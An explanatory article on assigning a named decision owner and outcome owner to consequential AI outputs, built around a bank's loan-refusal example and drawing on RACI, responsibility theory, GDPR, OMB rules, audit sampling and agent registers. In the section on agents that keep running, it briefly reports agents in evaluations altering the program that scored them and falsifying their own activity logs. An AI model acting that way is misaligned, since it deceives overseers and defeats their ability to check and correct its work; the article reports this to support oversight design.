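# Naming a decision owner and an outcome owner before an AI output is produced

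## What does it mean to name two people before an AI output exists?

Some organisations name two people to be responsible for an AI output before the system produces it. The decision owner may approve, refuse or stop the use of the output, and answers for whether that choice was sound on the information available at the time. The outcome owner answers for what happens once the output is in use, including monitoring, correction and redress. The practice is meant for recommendations, documents, decisions or actions that can materially affect people, money, safety or rights. It is not a settled standard, and the people who recommend it often use the same words with opposite meanings. Its parts come from older practices in project management, auditing and safety work.

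### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to go through personal-loan files and draft refusal letters that give reasons. Before the model drafts anything, the bank records Joan Tully, a senior credit officer, as the decision owner for refusals and Peter Haas, who runs customer lending, as the outcome owner.

On 3 March the system drafts a letter refusing a self-employed plumber an £18,000 loan for a van, giving irregular income as the reason. Tully has the file, the draft and the bank's lending rules in front of her. She can send the letter, overrule it and grant the loan, or halt the whole batch if the drafts look wrong. She sends it. The question she has to answer is whether that was right, given the file, the rules and what she knew of the system's weak spots. Her answer rests on the facts as they stood on 3 March, even if an auditor asks a year later.

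Haas still has to answer for the results. In May the plumber complains. In June the monthly figures show that the bank refuses self-employed applicants far more often than it did before it used the system. A check of forty files traces this to the system counting the gaps between large invoices as months without pay. Haas has to get the fault fixed or the drafting switched off, find the other applicants affected, reopen their cases and settle what the bank owes them. If he never looked at the figures, he answers for that too, even if Tully's decisions were sound.

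The two verdicts can differ. Tully may have judged the file carefully and still sent a letter that did harm. Or she may have approved a letter without opening the file, and it did no harm only because the applicant could not have repaid the loan anyway.

| | Decision owner | Outcome owner |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for | Whether using the output was sound on the information then available | What followed from using it, and what the organisation did about that |
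| Powers | Approve, refuse or stop the use | See the results, order corrections, reopen cases, have the use suspended |
| Duties | Examine the output and the evidence behind it; record reasons and objections | Monitor, correct, put harm right |
| Time span | From assignment until the output goes into use | From assignment until the effects have run their course, often months later |

The row of powers matters most, because naming people has no practical effect without them. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents in smaller companies, describes a reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to reject an output as "formally responsible but practically powerless". Its examples divide the work much as the bank does. An agent may draft a reply to a customer while the service department owns the relationship, or structure a proposal for fixing a defect while quality management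 owns the decision. Those owners are departments, though, and only a person can later explain what they were thinking when they made a decision.

### Two ways to read one chart

In its short form, the principle is to name who is accountable for the decision and who is responsible for the outcome. Many project managers will take these terms the other way round because of RACI. A RACI chart is a grid with tasks down the side and roles across the top, and each cell marks someone as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. In a RACI handout from Temple University, the accountable person "ultimately owns the outcome", and the responsible people do the work.

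RACI users also disagree among themselves about what the roles mean. *RACI Charting Basics and Analysis* (2016), a guide from the Association of American Medical Colleges, defines the accountable person as whoever must approve or veto a decision before anyone implements it. The responsible person takes the initiative, makes the first recommendation and "is on the line if nothing happens in the area".

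Such a chart for the bank's two people would have one row, "refuse personal loans", with an A under Tully and an R under Haas.

- A manager who learned RACI from Temple's handout concludes that Tully owns the outcome, and that she approves the work and makes the final decision besides. On this reading she holds both roles and Haas merely carries the refusals out. The plumber's complaint goes to Tully.
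- A manager who learned it from AAMC's guide concludes that Tully had the yes or no before the letter went out, and that Haas was to keep things moving. If the complaint has sat unread for a month, that is Haas's problem.

The letters on the chart are the same in both readings. AAMC's reading is closer to the two-owner principle but differs from it in two ways. AAMC's responsible person also prepares the recommendation, which the software does at this bank, and several people may share an R, whereas the outcome owner is one person. Smith and Erwin's *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)* combines the two readings, since its accountable person has a veto and is also "ultimately answerable for the activity or decision". Some versions of the chart spell out the A as "approve", which probably adds to the confusion.

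Writing on AI ethics is no more consistent. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 sets of principles and guidelines. Responsibility, or a related term such as accountability or liability, appeared in 60 of them but was rarely defined. Some held developers answerable, while others named designers, institutions or "industry". Under the Australian Government's *11. Accountability*, guidance for public agencies, the agency or the relevant decision-maker is to remain both "responsible and accountable" for a decision that involves AI, as though the two words meant the same thing. The terms "decision owner" and "outcome owner" at least specify what each person owns.

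### In charge beforehand, answering afterwards

Philosophers distinguish more consistently between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) defines the first as a duty to bring about some state of affairs in the future, while the second concerns an agent who has already produced one. Roughly, the first means being in charge and the second means being the person to blame. Haas is in charge of what happens to refused applicants from the day the bank names him, before anyone has been refused.

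Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, split the word further, into four senses that they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. At the bank they come apart like this:

- *Causal responsibility.* The language model is a cause of the bad letter. So is Tully, and so is whoever chose the model. Porter and colleagues require only that someone or something be *a* cause, not the main one.
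- *Role-responsibility.* Tully and Haas have duties that come with their positions. The model has a task and no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor, on this account, a moral agent.
- *Legal liability.* Somebody may face a legal sanction or have to pay. That may well be the bank, whoever's name is on the record.
- *Moral responsibility.* Whether Tully or Haas deserves blame stays open until somebody has heard them out.

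Naming two people in advance is an act in the second sense because it creates duties. Porter and colleagues offer four tests of whether duties are fit to give to anyone: they should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. If the bank also pays Haas a bonus for keeping compensation low, it fails the last test.

The two directions are connected. In an example from *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), someone takes charge of making sure that an algorithm does not discriminate against women, and an audit later finds that it favours men. It is then appropriate to hold that person responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues go further in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). Following the legal philosopher R.A. Duff, they hold that what a person was in charge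 of beforehand determines the scope of what that person must answer for afterwards. If nobody was in charge of refused applicants, an inquiry in June has no agreed standard to judge anyone by.

Answering is also different from taking the blame. For Baum and colleagues, being answerable means being open to a demand for reasons from people with the standing to make it. The plumber has that standing even if nobody can reconstruct why the system drafted what it did. Tully can reply with a justification (the refusal was correct given what was in the file) or an excuse (it was wrong, but nobody had told her that the system mishandled invoices). She can also deny that the letter caused the harm, or argue that harm of this kind lay outside her role, and she is open to blame only if her replies fail.

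Philosophers disagree about whether an owner who did nothing wrong must still answer for a harm. David Shoemaker ties answerability to the chance to respond, in the situation itself, to reasons against what one is doing. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, the owner had no such chance and, on his view, has nothing to answer for. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that anyone with a duty to guard against that type of harm had an earlier chance to take precautions, and so still owes an account, though perhaps not an apology.

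Baum and colleagues write about people who set the terms under which AI agents act, but if Kiener is right, the argument also applies to loan officers and gives the best reason for naming owners *in advance*. Haas could have asked in February for refusal figures broken down by type of employment. Someone the bank appoints in June to own the problem never had that chance and can answer only for how it is fixed. If Shoemaker is right, naming an owner in advance still settles who was in charge, but it does not guarantee that someone will have to answer for every harm.

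Liability is also distinct from accountability. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), accountable parties are those who step forward to answer for what happened, while liable parties step forward to compensate the victims. Because fault is sometimes impossible to trace, the law can impose strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault. Haas may explain what went wrong and arrange the plumber's compensation, while the bank pays it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) does include exposure to sanctions in its definition of accountability, alongside responsibility and answerability, but notes that scholars agree on it less. It also counts moral blame and lost business as sanctions.

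### What goes wrong without names

If no one is named, the trouble starts before any harm occurs. The credit desk, the compliance unit and the data team can all see the refusal figures, but each assumes that one of the others is monitoring them. This is diffusion of responsibility, and preventing it is the usual reason for charting tasks. Chapman (2024), writing on a variant of RACI for projects, describes work "falling through the cracks" because one team member wrongly assumed that another had taken it on. AAMC's guide warns of a row with no R in it, where everyone is waiting to approve, be consulted or be informed.

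The problem of many hands arises when a bad outcome occurs at a company and no single person is clearly responsible because so many people had a part in it. AI adds more contributing factors, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists some of them: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, and the output of software tools and other agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that autonomous agents may make responsibility so diffuse "as to lose its bite".

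Loi and Spielkamp describe a human-resources employee who ranks job applicants with software that is unsuited to the post she is filling. Her training did not cover the software's limits, her managers strongly encourage its use, and she does not have time to work without it. If asked for her reasons, she can give them honestly, but they will not satisfy anybody. Nobody is entitled to an explanation from her boss. The case is an argument against any scheme that names only the person who uses the software. At the bank, Tully would have to explain a fault that she could not have seen, while Haas, who could have commissioned the check, would not have to explain anything.

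People then look for someone to blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) opens with a bank much like this one, except that no owners were named. An audit finds that an AI-assisted lending team has been rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The loan officer followed the workflow, the vendor's model only "recommended", and compliance cannot find one decisive act.

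In four studies of errors in processing bank loans, each with between 296 and 602 participants, people rated a human as more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The difference was 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. It held even for participants who imagined themselves as the human and had no reason to think that they had done anything wrong. Participants apparently saw the AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to act otherwise. The scenarios were imagined and the researchers did not preregister the studies, so the size of the effect in a real bank is unknown. Still, the results suggest that leaving the names blank isn't neutral, because people may later assign responsibility to whoever worked most closely with the AI.

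Even if the bank is liable for what its AI system does, somebody has to be able to stop a letter before the system sends it to a customer. The obvious objection is that liability is enough and the bank can sort out its own staff. We regulate the manufacturer and the airline and hold them liable for an autopilot, and nobody asks who "owns" its output. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) takes this objection seriously, since organisations decide how much authority a system gets and which risks to accept, and liability makes them decide with more care. But unless the organisation builds its accountability into the deployment before the system acts, that accountability arrives mainly as "a postmortem fact". The organisation can do less of this where the system only reads data, but the bank's system writes to customers.

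Practitioners have reached a similar answer. In a self-published book on companies built around AI, Nakrani calls for separate owners before deployment for several things, including the business outcome, the human decision to accept the output, and the repair after harm. This is the closest published statement of the principle, though it rests on Nakrani's opinion. LSI, a British higher-education provider, prefers concrete roles to committees and lists who owns the business outcome separately from who can pause deployment.

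None of them assumes that naming two people relieves everyone else of responsibility. Baum and colleagues reject what they call the pie model, in which each additional responsible party reduces everyone else's share. The vendor can be fully answerable for a model that mishandles invoices while Haas is fully answerable for not noticing. With two people named, the bank knows whom to ask first.

### Where the idea comes from

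The RACI chart is the oldest precursor of this practice. According to *What Is RACI?*, a page by the software vendor microTOOL, the chart has no named inventor and managers have used it since the 1950s, at first under the name "linear responsibility chart". Its lasting contribution is the rule that each task has exactly one A, or accountable person, which AAMC's guide and Smith and Erwin both treat as rule number one. Smith and Erwin add that authority must accompany accountability, so that nobody answers for a decision they had no power to refuse.

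Apple names one "directly responsible individual", or DRI, for each item on an action list so that everyone leaves a meeting knowing whose job it is. Other technology companies have adopted the term. Naming a DRI establishes who is in charge, but it does not separate approving something from living with the results.

The British government's senior responsible owner is closer to an outcome owner. This official answers for whether a programme meets its objectives and delivers the promised benefits, which can take years. On the largest projects, the official receives a personal letter of appointment, and a parliamentary committee can call them in to explain.

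Smith and Erwin advise charting roles without personal names, so that the chart stays valid even if every post changes hands, whereas the DRI and the appointment letter depend on a named person. The bank needs both a role that outlasts its holder and a record of who held it on which date. Tully's part in the plumber's letter ended on 3 March, but if Haas leaves in April, the complaint in May has to reach a successor who knows they are now responsible for refused applicants.

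## Which AI outputs need named owners, and can one name cover thousands?

Naming two people for every piece of text an AI system produces would waste their time. The bank's model also summarises meetings and suggests subject lines for emails, and nobody needs to answer for a dull subject line. Names are worth the trouble only for consequential outputs, and five questions help to pick those out:

- *Severity.* How badly could one wrong output hurt one person? Without a van, the plumber may lose a month's work.
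- *Reversibility.* Can the bank undo the effect, and how soon? It can correct a misspelled name the same day. It cannot give the plumber back a contract that he turned down because he had no van.
- *Number of people.* One reminder letter with the wrong due date is a nuisance. If 40,000 customers get it and each pays a £12 late fee, the mistake costs them £480,000.
- *Legal effect.* Does the output create, change or end a right or a contract?
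- *A person in between.* Does anybody still decide something after the system produces the output and before it takes effect?

An AI output needs a named owner if it could cause severe harm or have a legal effect, even if it reaches only one person. Small harms also matter when they add up across many people, and effects that nobody can undo need attention beforehand. Having a person between the output and its effect changes how closely the owner must look, but it's a poor reason to have no owner, because that person may simply pass the output along.

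### How the law draws the line

According to the National Law Review, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, prohibits fully automated decisions that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone. Exceptions include that person's consent and necessity for a contract. On a simple reading, the article doesn't apply if an employee makes the final decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made that reading much less safe in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and passes the score to others. It argued that it decided nothing, since any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score. The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly"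 on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. An agency in SCHUFA's position needs its own decision owner, even though it never refuses anyone a loan. The regulation may still change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on amending data protection rules, which they will next negotiate with the other EU institutions, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

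US federal agencies use a different test. In memorandum M-25-21, the White House budget office (OMB) classes AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on civil rights, on access to services and opportunities such as credit, housing or employment, or on health, safety or critical infrastructure. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on federal loans, and an official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must say so in writing.

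*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) gives the most practical test of whether an AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision, which is to find what actually supplies the justification. The memo sets out the view of the federal personnel office, which Kupor directs, and is not an official determination by OMB. If an official reads the applicant's documents and reaches a conclusion from them, the justification comes from the official. The output is the principal basis if officials merely approve what the system produced, or if their recorded reasons for rejecting someone only restate the system's reasons.

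| | What brings an output inside the line | Does a person in between take it outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, simple reading | A fully automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Yes |
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Also a score on which a third party draws strongly | Not if that party draws strongly on the score |
| M-25-21 | An output that is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect | Not merely by being there |
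| Kupor's reading of M-25-21 | The same | Yes, if the record shows that the person's own judgement supplied the reasons |

If Joan Tully's note on refusing the plumber says only "irregular income", she has copied the draft, and on Kupor's test the software made the decision. If she writes that she added up twelve months of invoices and found them too low for the repayments, the decision is hers. The test is useful to any organisation, not just US agencies, because an auditor can apply it to a file.

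None of these rules depends on how many people an output reaches or whether anyone can undo its effect. They exist to protect individuals, and one refused applicant is enough for them to apply. A company that relies on them alone would miss the reminder letter with the wrong date.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), proposes an "AI Decision Matrix" that classifies decisions by their ambiguity and risk rather than by the person they affect. Ambiguity depends on how clearly the data determine the answer, and risk on how damaging a wrong decision would be and how hard it would be to reverse. The briefing draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law. Its examples come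 from One New Zealand, a telecoms provider that had more than fifty AI agents running in early 2026.

| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One New Zealand | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Building customer lists for marketing campaigns | A process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | Handle exceptions; a "risk owner" improves the system |
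| Exploratory | High | Low | Suggesting campaign ideas | Choose and revise |
| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | An executive sponsor leads, with AI in support |

They use "consequential" more narrowly than usual. A strategic decision can also affect people and money, so both high-risk types need named owners.

The matrix treats two equally risky decisions differently. One New Zealand lets agents upgrade plans because the rules are clear, with the fixed constraint that a customer's price must never be wrong. It keeps people in charge of the network's power use because they have to weigh cost against reliability, and no dataset can determine the right balance.

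Ambiguity is easy to misjudge. Months without payments could mean that the plumber is short of work or that his customers pay in large invoices, but the bank probably treated loan refusals as a low-ambiguity task because it has written lending rules. MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions*, a summary of the research, adds that ambiguity also depends on how far people agree on the answer. The bank could therefore test for ambiguity by giving the same forty files to two credit officers and counting how often they disagree. If they often do, the type of decision is too ambiguous to automate.

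Sebastian and colleagues also divide each decision into framing it, acting on it and learning from the results. Learning includes owning the outcome, so it is close to the outcome owner's job. Before the company One New Zealand deploys an agent, it names a business owner who is accountable for the agent's outcomes and for improving it. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance leader on the AI team managed it day to day. So at least one sizeable company names an owner for each agent, not for each output.

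This is evidence that companies can work this way, but not that it prevents errors. The interviewees were executives describing their own firms, One New Zealand approved material for the briefing, and the briefing gives no before-and-after error rates. It also reports that the company's marketing teams began with agents that suggested content and are now building agents that run whole campaigns, which moves the work from exploratory to strategic. An owner who accepted the job when the agent only made suggestions now has, in effect, a different job.

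### Why a name on every item fails at volume

Suppose a larger lender's system produces 10,000 letters a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, or about 333 hours in total. The lender would need about 42 full-time reviewers if each read for eight hours without a break, and 56 if each read for six. If one officer had to sign all 10,000 letters in an eight-hour day, she would have 2.9 seconds for each. By Kupor's test, the software would have made the decisions even though her name was on every letter.

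Two minutes may also be too short. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. If *κ* is five minutes, as in the paper's worked example, the 42 reviewers would find only 33% of the errors in their two-minute checks.

The same model shows how long it makes sense to check. Let *c* be the minutes needed to deal with an error after it goes out, and *R* the minutes needed to repair one that the reviewer catches. Checking saves time only while the system's error rate is above *κ*/(*c* − *R*). Lijo uses 600 minutes for *c* and 10 minutes for *R*, which makes the threshold 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 3% of the lender's drafts contain an error, the best checking time is 6.3 minutes a letter. Checking 10,000 letters would then take about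 132 reviewers, and 0.85% of the letters would still go out with errors.

Now suppose that fixed rules send 3% of the letters to a person. At two minutes each, those 300 letters take 10 hours a day. The rules are likely to pick out the difficult letters, so ten minutes each may be more realistic. That makes 50 hours a day, or six to seven people. This is affordable, but the other 9,700 letters a day go out unread, and somebody still has to be responsible for them.

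### Owning a class of outputs

Under class ownership, one named person owns a defined type of output. The procedure below combines practices that different organisations use separately. At the lender it might run like this:

1. *Define the class.* The decision owner describes which letters belong to it: decisions on unsecured loans of up to £5,000, for salaried applicants whose employer has confirmed their pay. The cases should be similar enough for one error rate to describe them. OMB applies the same idea when it tells agencies to streamline approval for uses that are closely related and carry similar risks.
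2. *Set limits.* The owner fixes what the system may do without asking, such as the largest loan, the number of letters a day and the version of the model. Software should enforce these limits, since an instruction in the prompt is only a request.
3. *Escalate exceptions.* A person decides any case that breaks a limit, has documents missing or leaves the model unsure.
4. *Sample the rest.* Auditors check a random selection of the letters that nobody read. They should look at the file before they see the system's reasons.
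5. *Suspend on a trigger.* The owner writes down in advance what will halt the class, for example four errors in a day's sample. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, compare such rules to stock exchanges, which stop trading at a level fixed in advance so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic.

Class ownership changes what the decision owner has to explain. If a customer complains about a letter the decision owner never saw, the owner can explain why she allowed letters of that kind to go out unread, what evidence she had, and why the customer's case fell inside the limits, but not what she was thinking when that letter went out. The job of the outcome owner, Peter Haas, changes less because he was already looking at monthly figures rather than single letters.

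The US government already requires something like a named owner for high-impact uses of AI. Before an agency deploys one, OMB requires an impact assessment signed by the individual who accepts the risk. That person first sees comments from a reviewer who took no part in development. OMB encourages agencies to choose a signer who is accountable for the mission outcome. One signature covers every output of that use, and the agency must safely discontinue the AI if the use doesn't comply with the minimum safeguards.

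But an EU lender that sends refusals unread is making fully automated decisions and needs one of Article 22's exceptions, even if someone is named as owner of the whole class of letters. Kupor likewise tells agencies that the absence of a warning flag can't replace a certification an official must give. A cautious lender might have a person decide every refusal and keep class ownership for letters with less at stake.

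### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose auditors check *n* letters at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of *n* clean letters in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*.

For the lender's 9,700 unread letters a day, this gives:

| Clean audits | Error rate is below about | Letters a day that could still be wrong | Audit time at two minutes each |
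|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 2.1% | 205 | 4.7 hours |
| 352 | 0.85% | 82 | 11.7 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 hours |

An owner who has seen 140 letters without an error can report that the error rate is below about 2.1%, but not that the system makes no mistakes. A system that gets 1% of its letters wrong will produce an error-free sample of 140 about a quarter of the time. If the auditors find one error, the bound rises to 3.3%.

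Lijo uses this formula to work out when a person may stop checking each item. In his example, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.85%, so a person must first check 352 drafts of the same kind of task and find no errors. He says a high score on a public benchmark cannot replace these checks.

The formula also assumes that the letters are alike. Suppose the lender had put self-employed applicants in the same class, where they made up 5% of the total. A sample of 140 letters would include about seven of theirs. If all seven were sound, the error rate for the self-employed could still be as high as 35%. A fault like the one that hurt the plumber could continue for weeks while the lender's overall record looked excellent. The lender should put such groups in a class of their own or take a separate sample of 140 from each.

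Two further assumptions often fail in practice. The first is that auditors notice every error. If they catch only a third, as in the two-minute check, 140 apparently clean letters support an upper bound on the error rate of about 6.4%, not 2.1%. The second is that the system stays the same. If the model, the prompt or the kind of applicant changes, the old audits no longer apply, and the count of clean letters has to restart from zero.

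If the rule for suspension is four errors in 140, a system that is wrong 1% of the time would halt needlessly about once in 19 daily samples, and one that is wrong 5% of the time would halt on 92% of days. A stricter trigger catches faults sooner but stops sound systems more often, and if false alarms are frequent, people will start to ignore them. The owner should choose the number knowing how often it would halt a sound system and how often it would halt a faulty one.

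Reviewers should also know the AI's measured error rate. Lijo had AI reviewers check short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When he told them that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it did, they checked seven fewer figures per brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewers knew the true rate. The experiment used a single AI model with explicit costs in its prompt, so it shows little directly about human staff. But it suggests that an out-of-date accuracy figure can do damage if the organisation uses AI to check AI.

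### Agents that keep running

A letter is finished once it is sent, but an AI agent may carry out a standing instruction repeatedly without fresh approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an agent "stores the instruction, not the purpose", and that it keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on.

Suppose Haas sets up an agent to email a payslip request to every applicant who has none on file. In June the bank starts to receive pay data directly from employers, so it no longer needs payslips. The agent keeps sending the emails, and some applicants give up. It is following Haas's instructions exactly, so no log shows an error.

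Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which each agent has four entries. For Haas's agent they might read:

- *Owner:* Peter Haas.
- *One-line purpose, in the owner's words:* "Get proof of income so that we can decide applications sooner."
- *Permissions, and no more than the purpose needs:* read the list of documents on file; send one standard email; no access to loan decisions.
- *Expiry date:* 30 September, when the agent stops unless somebody renews it.

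A successor can tell from the purpose when the instruction has become pointless. Someone has to look at the instruction when it expires, even if Haas left in April and nobody remembered the agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the arrangement to a power of attorney, which is in writing, names a person, has limits and can be revoked. They add that the system that watches an agent should write the log of what the agent did, and the agent never should. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs.

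The need seems real, though the figures for it are weak. In a 2026 survey cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in their systems, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. The survey was conducted for a vendor of control tools, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating its figures as rough. The register is an untested proposal. It can't list an agent that nobody reported, and people may renew entries without reading them. Each entry also names only one owner. An organisation that separates decision owners from outcome owners would need a second name on each entry, since the person authorised to switch an agent off isn't always the one who has to repair what it did.

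The same paper proposes a wider record of decisions inside AI laboratories, but the register would suit any company that uses agents.

### Who owns an error that the system failed to flag?

If the system escalates a case and the reviewer gets it wrong, the reviewer clearly bears some responsibility. It's less obvious who is responsible when the system should have escalated a case but didn't. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) offers a rule based on whether the error would have happened if a human had decided alone. The paper calls the error "inevitable" if so, and "avoidable" if not.

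| Error | Did the system ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | Yes | The human who decided |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |
| Avoidable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin assign responsibility for failing to flag a case even when the human would have got it wrong too. They accept that the missing flag made no difference to the result, but they judge the system by the standard it ought to meet, which includes asking for help when help might reduce the risk.

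They tried the rule on chest X-rays, from a set of 5,863 images, to detect pneumonia. A weak neural network diagnosed each image if it was confident and otherwise passed it to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor. The system made 2 inevitable errors that it had flagged, 83 inevitable errors that it had not, and 73 avoidable ones. Under their rule, the "doctor" is responsible for 2 of the 158 errors, and the AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible for the other 156. No real doctors took part, so the proportions may be very different in a hospital. But the main problem is likely to be common, because a rule that escalates only uncertain cases misses the ones where the model is confident but wrong.

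An AI system can't explain itself to a customer or pay compensation, so a company has to give its share of the responsibility to a person. The decision owner of the class is the natural choice if she approved the escalation rule. She should be able to show why the rule seemed adequate for a letter that nobody read, and what reviewers had found in samples of unflagged letters. An engineer who wrote the rule badly may also have to answer. The outcome owner answers if the errors were visible in the results and he did nothing about them.

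The rule has an important gap for a reviewer like Tully. Someone who would have judged a file correctly alone may get it wrong after reading a persuasive draft. By Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's definition, that error is avoidable, but a better flag would not have prevented it, because the case did reach a human. Their X-ray test couldn't reveal the problem because the weaker network didn't influence the stronger one's diagnosis.

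### Can a group of agents outrun its owners?

All of this assumes that somebody can answer for every outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that this becomes impossible once AI agents are autonomous enough. Their theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents form a loop, with each member's output influencing the next. They set four conditions for a legitimate way of assigning responsibility:

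- Only those who helped to cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability that they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
- At least one person or agent has a share that is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to one.

They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They argue that no member of the loop can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − *Λ*, where *Λ* is the lowest such product in the loop.

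In a loop of one person and two agents with *Λ* at 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 0.9. Nobody outside the loop caused the outcome, so the remaining 0.1 belongs to no one. In a loop of *k* members, the shares total less than 1 whenever *Λ* is above 1 − 1/*k*. This threshold, called the "horizon", is 0.667 for three members. On this account, more audits help only if they make the agents less autonomous.

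Even if the theorem is right, it covers few of the arrangements in use. Two of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a hospital system with a value of 0.175 and a group of trading agents with 0.621, fall below the threshold of 0.667. A third, in which officials review AI drafts of policy, has no loop, so the theorem doesn't apply at any level of autonomy. They exceed the threshold only by raising the trading agents' autonomy to 0.7. The figures are illustrative. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups show that the model is internally consistent, but they say this doesn't validate it for real systems.

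There is also reason to doubt the proof, because its foreseeability limit causes problems even without AI. Suppose Tully writes a refusal by hand and knows it has a 2% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, her share of the responsibility can't exceed 2%, and no one owns the other 98%. Most accidents are unlikely beforehand, so the proof's conditions would rule out full responsibility for most of them.

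The inference from autonomy to foresight also looks faulty. Someone who knows nothing about the agents' reasoning may still know that nine in ten applications are refused. That person can foresee a refusal with a probability of 0.9, however autonomous the agents are. The claimed limit of 1 − *Λ* doesn't account for what people know from past frequencies.

Finally, the requirement that shares add up to one is the pie model that Baum and colleagues reject. If the vendor and Haas can each be fully answerable for the same harm, there is no fixed total to divide between them. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole harm. They also grant that their result no longer holds if it's enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

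So the argument doesn't show that naming owners is futile, but the cause of an outcome is hard to trace in loops, where people and agents keep adjusting to each other. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing agents from observing reviewers' responses and adapting to them within the same round of decisions. At the bank, the drafting system would not learn from Tully's corrections during the day. The bank would collect them, test a new version on old files and ask her to approve that version before it drafts any letters.

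## When should one person hold both roles, and when should they be split?

The bank could have named Joan Tully for both roles. She would then have been responsible for each refusal she sent and for the complaints and monthly figures that followed. One owner is usually enough if that person understands the case, can change the result, soon learns how it turned out and gains nothing by approving carelessly. If any of these conditions fails, two owners are usually safer, but only if the outcome owner can stop the use of the output and the decision owner learns the outcome.

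### Who proposes and who approves

The main theory comes from Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They asked why large companies survive even though the managers who run them lose little of their own money when a decision goes wrong. They divide a decision into four steps:

1. *Initiation.* Someone proposes a course of action.
2. *Ratification.* Someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
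3. *Implementation.* Someone carries them out.
4. *Monitoring.* Someone measures how well the decision makers have done and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out a decision "decision management", and the same people usually do both. They call ratifying and monitoring it "decision control". They hypothesize that if the people who manage a decision don't bear much of the loss from it, someone else has to control it. They find this arrangement in large companies, mutual insurers, big professional partnerships and nonprofits, all of which have some kind of board at the top.

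This division doesn't quite match the one between decision owner and outcome owner. At the bank, the model proposes refusals on behalf of the lending business, Tully ratifies them and Peter Haas monitors the results. Both owners are mostly on the control side, so one independent person could do both jobs without breaking Fama and Jensen's rule. Tully would break it if she had set up the drafting system herself and her bonus depended on how many files it cleared. Haas already comes close to breaking it. He runs the business that gains from fast drafting and also measures how well the drafting works, so someone outside lending should see the same figures.

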